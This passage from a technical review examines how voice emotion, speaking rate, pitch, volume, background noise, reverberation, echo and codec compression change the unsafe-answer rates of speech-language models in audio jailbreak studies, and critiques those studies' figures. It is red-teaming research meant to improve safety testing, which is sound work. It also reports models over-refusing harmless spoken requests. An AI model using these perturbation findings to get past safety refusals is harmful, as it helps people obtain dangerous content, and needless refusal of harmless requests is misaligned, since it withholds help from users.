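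If intensity made no difference, each of the nine models with a single peak would have a one in three chance of peaking at medium, and five or more would do so about 14% of the time. The medium peaks are also small, exceeding the next-highest level by 1 to 17 answers out of 520. The two largest effects of intensity do not fit the claim. MiniCPM-o-2.6 had its high rate only for strong anger, and SALMONN 13B was safest at medium intensity, at 72.3% compared with 88.1% at low and 82.7% at high.

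For each model, the table covers only the emotion with the highest average rate. Comparing the three intensities across all five emotions in the study's data could answer the question better, with 2,600 requests per model at each level instead of 520.

### Why SALMONN 7B rarely refuses and is often harmless

SALMONN 7B responded to 87% of spoken requests without refusing, and 28% of its responses were unsafe, so at least 59% were neither refusals nor unsafe.

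Feng and colleagues do not describe what those answers contained. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of speaking styles, gives examples from other models. When requests contained spelled-out words, models often repeated the request instead of answering it. The model Ultravox often agreed to help but then provided nothing explicitly harmful. On plain speech, its non-refusal rate was 96%, but its rate of harmful answers was 4%.

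The results for individual emotions suggest that confusion plays a part in SALMONN 7B's results. Anger and fear had the most non-refusals but the fewest unsafe answers. A weaker tendency to refuse would have raised both, so the pattern is closer to that of the invented fan noise. At least 48% of answers to a neutral voice were neither refusals nor harmful, and at least 69% of answers to an angry voice.

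### Speed, pitch and volume as separate edits

Editing a finished clip changes fewer things at once than asking for an emotion. Cheng and colleagues applied such edits to the clips in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, and these are the changes in unsafe-response rate for the explicit questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Speed ×0.5 | Speed ×1.5 | Pitch −8 | Pitch −4 | Pitch +4 | Pitch +8 | Volume ×2 | Volume ×5 | Volume ×10 |
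|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | +2.8 | −2.6 | −3.1 | +1.5 | −0.4 | −2.4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| SpeechGPT | −0.8 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −5.6 | −13.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −4.4 | +1.1 | −5.1 | −2.6 | −5.1 | −3.2 | −1.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| SALMONN-7B | +13.3 | +14.3 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +8.8 | +14.4 | +21.3 | +21.4 |
| SALMONN-13B | +16.8 | −22.9 | +11.5 | +6.0 | +17.6 | +24.1 | +16.1 | +20.5 | +19.9 |
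| VITA-1.5 | +2.2 | −0.5 | +3.0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +4.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| R1-AQA | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | +1.6 | −2.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +7.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The pitch columns are in semitones. The speed edit is time-stretching, which leaves pitch unchanged. The formula printed for it describes resampling, which would change the pitch, but the accompanying text and the software command both indicate that pitch stays the same.

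Except in the two SALMONN models, halving the speed or raising it by half changed no rate by more than 4.4 points. The small effect of half speed is surprising because it makes speech sound very unnatural. Models may still process slow speech well because it keeps every sound and the encoder produces more vectors for it.

Pitch has a more regular effect. In 15 of 18 comparisons, shifting the pitch by eight semitones changed the rate more than shifting it by four. Raising and lowering the pitch by eight semitones both increased the rate in four of the nine models, and both decreased it in three. The size of the shift therefore seems to matter more than its direction. An upward shift of eight semitones multiplies every frequency by 1.59, including the energy peaks that distinguish one vowel from another, so the result sounds more like a cartoon character than like someone with a naturally high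 voice.

Cheng and colleagues also split clips into equal segments and raised the pitch in steps, for example by 0, 2, 4 and 6 semitones. All three versions of this edit lowered SALMONN-7B's rate by at least 25 points, although every constant shift in pitch had raised it. An abrupt jump mid-sentence may distort the words more than a constant shift does.

The volume edit usually covers only the first second, so it is weak evidence about people who speak loudly throughout. Even a tenfold increase changed the rate by five points or less in seven of the nine models, but doubling the volume of the opening raised it by more than 14 points in both SALMONN models.

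### SALMONN-13B and opposite effects of speed

SALMONN-13B gave unsafe answers to 31.3% of explicit questions when the audio was unedited, about 48% when it was slowed to half speed, and about 8% when it was sped up to 1.5 times the original speed. With 2,497 questions, these differences are too large to be explained by chance. For implicit questions, the share of unsafe answers also rose with slow speech, by 3.0 points, and fell with fast speech, by 8.4 points.

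The simplest explanation is that the model understands slow requests well enough to give harmful answers but understands fast ones badly and answers off topic. The speech recognition results in *PAREDA* make this plausible. But the smaller SALMONN model, which shares the design, had a rate of unsafe answers 14.3 points higher on the fast explicit questions and 4.2 points lower on the fast implicit ones. If fast speech were too hard for the shared design, the rate should have fallen on both sets.

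*Jailbreak-AudioBench* counted an answer as unsafe only if it had at least 50 words, which may account for part of the effect if speed changed the length of the answers. Feng and colleagues set no minimum length in their emotion tests, and the same model had an unsafe-response rate of 72.9% when the requests were spoken in a neutral voice. The requests and the judge were also different, but the gap between the two studies' rates is large enough that *Jailbreak-AudioBench* may have left out many short harmful answers.

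Of the 20 edits, 18 raised SALMONN-13B's rate, including one that only doubled the volume for a second, so side effects of saving or converting the edited files could have contributed to the rise for slow speech. These side effects could not explain the fall for fast speech, which went against the trend.

Publishing the lengths of the answers and a measure of comprehension would help distinguish most of these possibilities. Without them, the result shows that speaking rate can greatly change SALMONN-13B's answers but is weak evidence that slow speech weakens the model's safety training.

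### Speaking styles with the words unchanged

More recent studies vary whole speaking styles. For *StyleBreak*, Li and colleagues tested four open models with 200 AdvBench requests. When emotion was the only style attribute they varied, the rate of harmful answers rose by about nine percentage points on average. The rate also differed between voices of different ages and genders, which Li and colleagues attribute to pitch. The pitch edits in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* do not support this explanation, since raising and lowering the pitch usually had similar effects. The synthesiser used for *StyleBreak* also copied each style from different recordings, so the speaker and the microphone could change along with the emotion or age.

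Li and colleagues then combined the styles with emotional rewording and gave each request three attempts. These are the harmful-answer rates averaged over the four models:

| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Plain speech | 4.5% |
| Emotional rewording | 12.1% |
| Emotional rewording and random voice styles | 19.2% |
| Emotional rewording and voice styles chosen by a trained search program | 26.9% |

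Changing the voice added about seven points to the effect of changing the words, and choosing the voice for each request added almost eight more. Both gains come from trying several versions, so they do not measure the effect of a single emotional voice.

Qian and Li report much larger effects from single attempts. They removed five requests for faults such as transcription errors and played the remaining 95 to Qwen2-Audio in a neutral manner and in five others. The model gave unsafe answers to 4 requests in the neutral manner and to between 28 and 38 in each of the others. Four of the five other manners used the same synthetic voice as the neutral clips. An answer counted as unsafe if a majority of three judges labelled it harmful and it had more than 50 tokens of substance.

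These numbers conflict with the two earlier studies of the same model:

| Study | Qwen2-Audio, unaltered or neutral | Qwen2-Audio, altered voice |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, five emotions | 1.5% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues, speed, pitch and volume edits | 16.8% | 11.7–17.9% |
| Qian and Li, five manners of speaking | 4.2% | 29.5–40.0% |

Chance cannot explain the gap, and neither can the difficulty of the requests, because the neutral rates in the first and third studies are similar. Qian and Li seem to have judged responses more strictly than Feng and colleagues, which should have made Qian and Li's rates lower. The remaining possible explanations are the synthesiser, the processing of the clips and any typed instruction that accompanied them. Feng and colleagues have published their clips, so someone could run them through the other study's procedure. The reverse is impossible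 because Qian and Li withheld their data and code to prevent misuse. Until someone reconciles the results, the larger body of checked clips deserves more weight, and it shows little effect of emotion on this model.

If the larger effect is real, it looks like a single weakness, with the same requests prone to unsafe answers under almost any departure from neutral speech. The six versions produced 166 unsafe answers, which came from only 44 requests. On average, each of these requests produced unsafe answers in nearly four of the six versions, even though the altered versions ranged from 120 to 235 words a minute and differed greatly in pitch. If unsafe answers had been independent across versions, about 84 of the 95 requests would have produced at least one.

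The effect was smaller in GPT-4o, which gave an unsafe answer to at least one version of 15 of the 95 requests (16%), compared with about 2% in a single neutral attempt. Six attempts at a 2% rate would produce at least one unsafe answer for up to about 12% of requests, so repetition could account for most of the increase. Qian and Li also recorded three people reading 20 requests in two non-neutral manners. Of the 60 recordings in each manner, 19 in one and 25 in the other got unsafe answers. They do not report a neutral rate for the same speakers, so these figures do not measure how much the manner of speaking contributed.

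### Harmless requests and other behaviour

Tone and pace can also affect how often a model refuses a harmless request. *AOR-Bench* used requests that sound harmful until the listener takes the background sounds into account. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a neutral voice, 44.5% in a happy one and 45.5% in a fearful one. Gemini-2.5 refused slightly more often when the voice was happy (68.5%) or fearful (67.3%) than when it was neutral (65.8%). Faster speech increased Gemini-2.5's refusals and reduced those of MiMo-V2-Omni. Each condition had about 500 clips, so differences of two or three points may be chance. The study found no consistent pattern across models and suggests that current models may not perceive such cues well enough to respond to them.

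Fast speech also seems to make models slightly more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. *Hearing is Believing?* compared speech at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times normal speed and found that slower speech generally reduced this tendency and made models more likely to accept corrections. The trend was weak and did not hold in every test, but it shows that speed can change a model's responses even in conversations that don't involve harmful requests.

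## Background noise, reverberation and echo

Noise and echoes change the sound after it leaves the speaker's mouth. A tester can add them to a finished recording with simple arithmetic, so the voice, words and pace stay the same. Knowing how much a given setting degrades the speech is harder, and published studies are often vague or inconsistent about this.

### Adding noise at a chosen level

Noise adds to speech. If x(t) is the speech at time t and n(t) is a recording of noise, the noisy clip is

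y(t) = x(t) + γ n(t)

where γ turns the noise up or down. Testers choose γ to reach a target signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise, in decibels. Power is the average of the squared sample values, so

SNR = 10 log₁₀( P_speech / (γ² P_noise) )

and therefore

γ = √( P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)) )

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01, the noise recording has a power of 0.04, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels. Then γ = √(0.01 / (0.04 × 10)) ≈ 0.16, and the scaled noise has a tenth of the power of the speech. At 0 decibels the two have equal power, and at −10 decibels the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

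The same target signal-to-noise ratio can mean different amounts of noise, depending on how speech power is measured. If a third of a clip is silence, averaging over the whole clip gives a speech power 1.8 decibels lower than averaging over only the spoken parts, so the tester adds less noise. Mixing noise into a quiet recording also leaves out the Lombard effect, the tendency of people in noisy places to speak louder, at a higher pitch and more slowly.

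### Why babble differs from a steady hiss

Noise masks, or hides, a speech sound when it has more energy than the sound in the same frequency band at the same moment. Masking affects consonants first. The "th" in "thin" can be nearly 30 decibels weaker than the vowel in "law", so noise that leaves every vowel audible can still remove the difference between "thin" and "fin".

White noise has equal energy at every frequency. The upper mel bands are wider and collect more of it, so it mostly masks the weak, high-frequency parts of consonants. It is also constant over time, so a neural network can learn to discount it. Babble, the sound of several people talking, has its energy in the same bands as the speaker's voice and rises and falls at about the pace of syllables. A recogniser may transcribe the wrong person's words if there are only a few talkers, but with dozens the babble becomes a steadier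 murmur.

### Reverberation and single echoes

In a room, sound reaches the microphone directly and then again many times after bouncing off walls and furniture. The impulse response h records all these arrivals for one short click. Speech can be treated as a long series of clicks of different sizes, and convolution adds up the room's response to each of them:

y(t) = Σₖ h(k) x(t − k)

If the impulse response h is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and the original sound is 4, 2, convolving them gives 4, 4, 2, 0.5, which lasts twice as long as the original. At 16,000 samples a second, a 0.6-second impulse response has 9,600 values, so each output sample combines up to 9,600 samples of the speech.

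Reverberation time, or RT60, is the time a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels after its source stops. In a room with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, the tail of a vowel drops by 16 decibels in 160 milliseconds, the span of one encoder vector in Qwen3.5-Omni, and can still mask a weak consonant. In a hall with an RT60 of two seconds, it drops by only about 5 decibels in that time. Unlike noise, which masks weak sounds, reverberation masks sounds that follow a loud one and fills the gaps between words. Reflections are weaker than the direct sound when the speaker is close to the microphone, but stronger when the speaker is across the room.

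A single echo is the simplest case. It adds one delayed, quieter copy of the speech:

y(t) = x(t) + α x(t − Δ)

With α = 0.5, the copy is 6 decibels weaker than the original. It makes syllables overlap but leaves no long reverberant tail.

### Crowd, machine and white noise on nine models

Three of the 20 edits in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* add background noise. The table gives the changes in unsafe-response rate that Cheng and colleagues found, in percentage points, for the explicit questions and then the implicit ones:

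| Model | Crowd noise | Machine noise | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | +0.8 / −1.1 | +0.7 / +0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 |
| SpeechGPT | −6.5 / −0.2 | −5.5 / −0.2 | −0.4 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −7.7 / −2.0 | −6.1 / −1.3 | −4.6 / −1.0 |
| SALMONN-7B | +16.1 / +5.6 | +20.3 / +5.9 | +7.0 / +4.9 |
| SALMONN-13B | +27.6 / +7.7 | +28.6 / +9.2 | +22.3 / +5.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | +4.4 / +0.9 | +0.2 / +0.3 | +0.4 / +0.3 |
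| R1-AQA | −1.6 / −2.0 | −2.2 / −1.4 | +1.2 / −0.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | +1.9 / +0.5 | −1.1 / −0.2 | −4.3 / −1.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | +0.8 / +0.4 | 0 / +1.7 | 0 / −0.4 |

Noise raised SALMONN-13B's rate on explicit questions from 31% to between 54% and 60%, while crowd noise lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 16.8% to 9.1%. As with the other edits, the drop for Qwen2-Audio could mean more refusals or less comprehension.

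On the explicit questions, crowd noise raised or lowered the rate more than white noise did in eight of the nine models. Several of these differences are tiny, but the pattern is what we would expect if crowd noise is more disruptive than white noise at the same level.

The paper gives an SNR of −30 decibels, but the noise was probably weaker than the speech. At −30, the noise would have 1,000 times the power of the speech, and nobody could make out the questions. *AnchorPrompt*, a 2026 study discussed below, treats audio as unanswerable even at −20. Yet BLSP gave unsafe answers to about 48% of the explicit questions with or without noise, which would be very strange if the noise had drowned them out. The noise may have been 30 decibels below the speech, which is barely noticeable. Or the −30 may be a volume setting relative to the loudest sound a file can hold, which would put the noise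 perhaps 10 to 15 decibels below typical speech. The code and clips are public, so someone could measure the ratio.

If the noise was barely noticeable, SALMONN's large increases are probably weak evidence of how noise affects it. Doubling the volume of the first second also raised its rate by at least 14 points, so side effects of saving or converting the files may again have contributed.

### Five models under reverberation

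The largest reported effects of any channel factor come from Roh and colleagues. Besides the accented voices described earlier, they used spoken requests in six languages and altered every clip in five ways: the whisper effect, a single echo, and reverberation with three different impulse responses. The same five models answered, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

Only two of the three impulse responses represent physical spaces, one a room with a reverberation time of about 0.6 seconds and the other a railway setting. The third, called Teisco after a make of electric guitar, reproduces the resonance of guitar equipment. We can learn little from it about people talking in rooms, but it produced the average rise of 27 points that the paper emphasises.

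The table shows the average rise in unsafe-response rate over the five models, in percentage points, with Whisper-large-v3's word error rate on the altered clips in brackets:

| Language | Unsafe, unaltered | Echo | Guitar | Room | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% | +0.5 (9%) | +15.6 (16%) | +25.6 (38%) | +26.4 (48%) |
| French | 4.8% | +11.7 (13%) | +26.7 (24%) | +27.0 (58%) | +21.7 (71%) |
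| Spanish | 5.4% | +12.9 (5%) | +27.2 (19%) | +28.4 (38%) | +23.2 (80%) |
| German | 12.3% | +16.2 (14%) | +29.3 (35%) | +19.8 (75%) | +20.7 (63%) |
| Italian | 6.5% | +15.5 (11%) | +34.0 (32%) | +20.3 (84%) | +22.2 (95%) |
| Portuguese | 6.3% | +13.6 (12%) | +31.8 (28%) | +18.8 (95%) | +18.9 (71%) |
| **Average** | **6.2%** | **+11.7** | **+27.4** | **+23.3** | **+22.2** |

These averages come from the rates for individual models. For English in the room, the published average is two points lower because its calculation subtracts the starting rate twice.

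Reverberation raised the rate in all 90 combinations of impulse response, language and model, a more consistent effect than that of any factor discussed so far. Two of the models also appear in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, where noise lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate and had small, mixed effects on MiniCPM-o-2.6. Here the three reverberations raised Qwen2-Audio's rate on English requests by 10 to 21 points and MiniCPM-o-2.6's by 17 to 29. Reverberation may exploit a weakness that noise does not, or it may only have been much stronger than the noise, since neither study matched the two for how much they damaged the words.

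Roh and colleagues say that English is less vulnerable than other languages and suggest this is because models have had more English training data. Their results support the claim for echo and the guitar response, where English rose by about half as much as German. But English rose by 5.8 points more than German in the simulated room and 5.7 points more in the simulated railway setting, where it had the largest rise of all six languages.

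### Errors in the published figures

Some entries in the published tables look like copying mistakes. In their text, Roh and colleagues report that the whisper effect raised Ultravox's rate on German requests by 42.21 points, to 47.79%, but the guitar response has exactly the same figures for that model and language. Nine of the 25 non-English entries for the whisper effect match a reverberation entry for the same model and language to two decimal places. With so many possible values, this cannot be chance, so the average rise of 11.7 points for whispering is unreliable. For accented English, where no entries match in this way, the whisper effect added little more than one point.

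Three echo entries also match railway entries, and a few reverberation entries match each other. DiVA has the same rate, 34.71%, in three languages for the guitar response. Correcting these entries would change some averages by several points, but it could hardly remove increases that appear in every model and language.

The strength of the echo is also unclear. The text gives a delay of 0.2 seconds and an α of 0.3, the printed code has an α of 0.5, and a follow-up experiment on German speech lists the baseline as 0.3 seconds and an α of 0.6. The German rates in the follow-up match the main results exactly, so the main experiment probably used the last pair of values. The echo would then be only 4.4 decibels weaker than the voice, which is stronger than the paper's formula suggests.

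This follow-up is the only experiment here that varies the strength of a distortion without changing its type. The average unsafe-response rate for German was 12.3% with no echo, 17.2% with an α of 0.1 and 28.5% at the baseline, and it rose again with a louder echo. This steady rise is good evidence that the echo itself affects the rate. But an echo with an α of 0.1 is 20 decibels weaker than the voice and should barely affect intelligibility, so part of the first five-point rise may come from the processing. Running the same processing with α set to zero would show how much.

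### Whether the models still understood

The word error rates in the table are high for an ordinary room. Whisper got 38% of the words wrong for the American voice in the simulated room. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark of speech recognition at a distance, tested many recognisers in simulated rooms. Their average error rate was 4.4% close to the microphone and 10.1% at a distance with little background noise. It reached 41.3% only with much louder noise. Roh and colleagues' room was therefore probably harsher than its 0.6-second reverberation time suggests. Some impulse responses made for music leave out the direct sound because musicians mix the original signal back in. The code that Roh and colleagues printed does not do this, so with such a response the models would have received only reflections.

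Average error rates can also mislead, because a few transcripts can dominate them. The worst errors in *FFASR* were insertions. When a segment was quiet or contained only noise, recognisers repeated phrases or made up whole sentences. If Whisper transcribes nine 12-word requests perfectly but adds 120 invented words to the tenth, the average error rate is 100%. The 95% for Italian in the railway setting could therefore mean that nearly all the speech was unintelligible, or that most of it was clear but a few transcripts contained many invented words. Publishing the median would distinguish the two.

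The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its text gives average word error rates of 158% for the railway setting, 149% for the room and 74% for echo, while the table gives 71%, 65% and 11%. The table's echo figures are more believable because they are close to those for accented English with the same echo. The text's higher averages may include two languages that are in the dataset but not in the results.

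Taken at face value, the table shows that the unsafe-response rate rises most when distortion is moderate. It rose by an average of 12 points where the word error rate was below 15%, 27 points between 15% and 40%, and 22 points above 40%. This pattern fits a mixture of two effects described earlier, in which moderate distortion weakens refusal or hides the words that would trigger it, and heavier distortion makes some answers too confused to be harmful.

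The Spanish echo results are the best evidence that models can fail to refuse even when the words stay clear. Whisper made errors on only 5% of the words, fewer than in English, yet the average unsafe-response rate rose from 5.4% to 18.3%. Leaving out the one Spanish entry that duplicates a railway entry hardly changes the rise. Judging errors are also unlikely to explain it, because the human check of Llama Guard 3 used echo clips and found one false alarm and no missed unsafe answers among 50 Spanish responses. Whisper is a separate recogniser, but all five models use parts of it, so its transcripts are a better guide than usual to what the models could recognise.

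There is no such check for reverberation, the condition that produced the card-game answer wrongly labelled unsafe. False alarms could account for some of the increase but seem unlikely to account for all of it, because they would have to affect roughly a quarter of all answers.

Roh and colleagues say in their slides that accuracy on harmless questions stayed high "even with perturbations". But in the paper they do not mention altering the clips behind the 67.4% they cite, so the figure may not measure comprehension under reverberation.

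### An accent and an echo together

Roh and colleagues applied the same five effects to the accented voices. The six voices trained on accented English had almost the same unsafe-response rate as the American voice before any alteration. These are the average rises after it, in percentage points:

| Effect | American voice | Six accented voices | Extra rise with an accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | +0.5 | +7.7 | 7.2 |
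| Guitar | +15.6 | +32.6 | 17.0 |
| Room | +25.6 | +29.7 | 4.1 |
| Railway | +26.4 | +26.4 | 0.0 |

The last column estimates the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both changes are present. A trained accent or an echo alone had little effect, but together they raised the rate by nearly eight points. In the railway setting, the accents made no difference. The paper's headline result is a rise of 57 points for one model and one accent. More of that rise came from the room than from the accent, because the same model's rate rose by 39 points for the American voice in the same room.

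The comparison is not exact, because the American set has more requests and each accent has only one speaker.

The results for echo suggest a reason for the interaction. Unsafe responses rose by 0.5 points for the American voice, 3.8 for the Philippine, 6.7 for the Australian, 6.6 for the Singaporean, 8.1 for the Nigerian, 11.6 for the South African and 9.4 for the Kenyan. This is nearly the order of Whisper's word error rates, which increase from the American voice to the Kenyan, with the Australian and Singaporean tied. Apart from the Kenyan voice, the error rates span only 2.5 points, too little for the extra misheard words to produce the extra unsafe answers directly. More likely, both numbers reflect how well a Whisper-based frontend handles each voice under echo. The pattern does not extend to other languages, since Spanish had the lowest error rate but a large rise.

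The foreign-language voices reading English started at 12.8% and the trained accents at 2.5%, but with the guitar response they reached 36% and 35%. If the effects of mispronunciation and reverberation had simply added up, the foreign-language voices would have reached about 45%. In Ultravox, the room and the railway setting raised the rate for every trained accent but lowered it for five of the seven foreign-language voices. The other two had the lowest starting rates. Speech that was already hard for the model to process may have become too garbled to produce a harmful answer.

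These results fit a common cause better than separate causes. In the spatial picture from earlier, each change that makes speech less familiar would move a request closer to the edge of the region where the model refuses, and a second change would push more requests across that edge. But all five models share Whisper components, so the common cause could be a weakness of Whisper rather than of speech-language models in general.

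### Why the signal edits of 2026 did less

In the May 2026 comparison by Feng and colleagues, trying 20 signal variants of each request, many with noise or echo, raised the average unsafe-response rate only from 0.071 to 0.223, even though one successful variant was enough for a request to count. In the earlier study, a single reverberation effect raised the rate for English by 16 to 26 points. Four differences between the studies could explain this gap.

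The distortion was much weaker in the 2026 trial than in the earlier study. Whisper's average error rate was 1.9% on the trial's clips, compared with between 16% and 48% on the reverberant American clips. Feng and colleagues used echoes with an α of 0.25 or 0.3, which appear to be about half as strong as the earlier ones. The louder of their two white noises had an amplitude of 0.006. If the speech has a power of 0.01, as in the worked example, the SNR is at least 24 decibels, and the noise is like a quiet fan across the room. The 25% intelligibility gate also kept the speech clear. The average clip from the earlier study's room would have failed it.

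The 2026 study also applied its signal edits only to English. In the earlier study, an echo raised the rate for American English by only half a point, so the two studies agree that mild distortion of standard English has little effect.

The models were newer, and none appeared in the earlier study. But age alone does not explain much. Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both came out in 2025, yet Qwen3-Omni gave an unsafe answer to at least one signal variant for 1% of requests and Audio Flamingo 3 did so for 62%.

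Finally, the judges used different criteria. The 2026 judge was given the original request and counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave concrete help with that request. Llama Guard 3 applies general categories of harmful content, so it can flag an answer unrelated to the request. This difference matters most when distortion makes a model answer the wrong question.

The strength of the distortion is probably the main reason, but the evidence cannot separate its effect from that of the judge. Playing the reverberant American clips to the ten newer models and scoring every answer with both judges would separate the two. If the newer judge labelled far fewer answers unsafe than the older one did, much of the earlier increase would be an artefact of scoring.

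### Noise and rooms in tests of ordinary tasks

Most studies that control noise carefully measure whether a model can perform ordinary tasks and do not include harmful requests. *VoiceBench* (2024), an early benchmark of voice assistants, tested them with distant speech, babble, white noise, lost data packets and a range of reverberation times. It included these conditions because people use assistants in homes, vehicles and public places.

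*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared models that take in sound directly with cascades. The task was to turn spoken commands into structured instructions for software, in clean speech and in babble at five SNR levels. The direct models generally identified commands and intentions better, especially in severe noise, but their advantage was less consistent for details such as names. A cascade passes only one transcript to the language model, whereas the continuous vectors in a direct model can preserve partial evidence about an unclear word.

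This advantage could make a model more or less safe. The model might recognise that a partly audible request is harmful and refuse it, or it might work out what the user wanted and answer, where a cascade would have responded to a garbled transcript. No published test has compared refusals in the two designs at the same noise levels.

*FFASR* suggests that such a test would be worthwhile. The recognisers all had error rates between 3.8% and 5.4% when the speaker was close to the microphone, but their error rates differed by about 30 percentage points in loud noise at a distance. Small, compressed versions of Whisper lost the most accuracy, and large speech-language models were among those that lost less. Two voice products with similar safety and accuracy scores on clean speech might therefore behave very differently in a noisy kitchen.

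Models also tend to answer when they have heard almost nothing. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about audio, including clips in which noise had 100 times the power of the sound. A trained prompt reduced the share of questions they answered about these noisy clips to between 3% and 13%, while they declined fewer than 0.3% of questions about clean clips. A written instruction to decline when the audio was insufficient also reduced guessing in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it made the model decline up to a third of the questions about clean clips. This result shows that a cautious instruction can easily make a model decline questions about clear speech too, although declining for lack of evidence differs from refusing a harmful request.

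The same study found that reverberation changed a model's answers to about a third of the questions in one set, although its accuracy fell by only 7.4 points.

None of the three safety studies measured refusals of harmless requests under noise or reverberation. Feng and colleagues played harmless requests only in unaltered speech, Cheng and colleagues included none, and Roh and colleagues scored answers to their harmless questions for accuracy, not refusals. *AOR-Bench* combines harmless requests with background sound, but the sound provides context for the request rather than interfering with it. A tester could begin to fill this gap by playing harmful and harmless requests through a loudspeaker in a few ordinary rooms and measuring the SNR and reverberation time in each.

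## Filtering, telephone bandwidth and codec compression

Even when someone speaks in a quiet room, the audio can change a lot before it reaches the model. The phone or laptop cleans up the sound, a codec compresses it, the network loses parts of it, and the model's software converts what arrives to its own sampling rate. OpenAI's original warning mentioned low-quality input audio. A poor connection is probably the most common example, but it is also the factor with the least evidence about refusals.

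### What happens on a call

The device usually processes the sound first by suppressing steady noise, cancelling sound from its own loudspeaker and evening out the volume. This helps human listeners, but it can remove quiet consonants or cut off the start of a sentence.

A filter removes the frequencies that a connection cannot carry. A traditional telephone call uses 8,000 samples a second, so nothing above 4,000 hertz gets through.

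The codec divides the sound into short frames, and the network sends them in packets. With one 20-millisecond frame per packet, a seven-second request takes 350 packets, and a loss rate of 2% removes seven of them. If the losses are scattered, the receiving software can fill each gap by extending the sound before it, and few listeners will notice. If all seven packets are lost in a row, 140 milliseconds of sound disappear, which is long enough to remove a short word such as "not".

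Lost packets also affect the sound of the voice. *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (2025) proposes a codec that resists packet loss. In its tests, as more packets were lost, pitch errors grew faster with the standard codecs Opus and AAC than with the proposed codec. Pitch carries much of a speaker's emotion, so a bad connection could alter the emotion in speech as well as the words.

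At the receiving end, software converts the sound to the sample rate the model expects. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 samples a second adds values between the existing ones but cannot restore the missing frequencies. In a frontend with 128 mel bands, roughly 30 lie above 4,000 hertz and stay almost empty. The model can therefore receive quite different sound from the same person depending on whether they phone or use an app.

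### Telephone, internet and neural codecs

The standard telephone codec, G.711, takes 8,000 samples a second and stores each in 8 bits, which gives 64,000 bits a second. It uses fine steps for quiet sounds and coarse ones for loud sounds. *On the Language and Gender Biases* (2025), a study of codecs, contrasts telephone codecs such as G.711 with Opus, which Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and YouTube use.

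For speech, Opus predicts each sample from the previous ones and sends mainly the prediction error. For music, it converts each frame into frequencies and stores their strengths with limited precision. Video-calling apps adjust the bitrate as network conditions change, according to *Enabling American Sign Language Communication Under Low Data Rates* (2025), so the quality can change mid-sentence. *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025) notes that Opus switches at low bitrates to a narrowband mode that drops everything above 4,000 hertz. MP3 also converts audio into frequencies, and it uses less data for sounds that louder ones mask. At low bitrates, it usually loses the highest frequencies and can make speech sound watery.

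A neural codec learns its compression from recordings. Its encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a codebook replaces the vector with the number of the closest stored entry. Many neural codecs then use another codebook to describe the error left by the first, another for the error left after that, and so on. Tseng and Harwath (2025), in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, give the bitrate as

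bitrate = frames per second × number of codebooks × bits per code

Each code from a 1,024-entry codebook takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 75 frames a second and eight codebooks, the bitrate is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second, or 6 kbit/s. Using only the first four codebooks halves this to 3 kbit/s but increases the error in the sound.

Here is what a seven-second request takes up in different forms:

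| Form | Bitrate | Size of the request | Highest frequency it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits a sample | 256 kbit/s | 224,000 bytes | 8,000 Hz |
| Telephone (G.711) | 64 kbit/s | 56,000 bytes | 4,000 Hz |
| MP3 at a low bitrate | 24 kbit/s | 21,000 bytes | depends on the encoder |
| Opus at its lowest bitrate | 6 kbit/s | 5,250 bytes | 4,000 Hz |
| Neural codec in the example, 24,000 samples a second | 6 kbit/s | 5,250 bytes | 12,000 Hz |
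| Apertus 1.5 tokeniser | 0.48 kbit/s | 420 bytes | 12,000 Hz |

The last row is calculated from figures given earlier. The tokeniser produces 40 tokens a second, and each token is one of 4,096 codes, which takes 12 bits. That makes 480 bits a second, less than a hundredth of the data in a telephone call.

Telephone filtering does the most damage to "s", "f" and "th". Much of the hiss of an "s" lies above 4,000 hertz, so "sail" and "fail" are easy to confuse over the phone. Vowels survive well because their main energy peaks are at lower frequencies. A neural codec can in principle keep the high frequencies, but all five that Tseng and Harwath tested weakened sounds above 2,000 hertz. Two, HiFi-Codec and SpeechTokenizer, did so abruptly enough to risk losing hissing consonants.

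### A codec on the line and a codec inside the model

A codec can affect a speech-language model in two places. One is the line, where the codec compresses the sound and then turns it back into a waveform. The model's frontend processes this waveform like any other recording, so the codec's distortion changes the spectrogram, as noise and echo do.

When a language model's input is a tokeniser's discrete codes, any distortion that changes a code gives the model a different symbol. In a phone call to such a model, the telephone codec compresses the speech before the tokeniser compresses it again.

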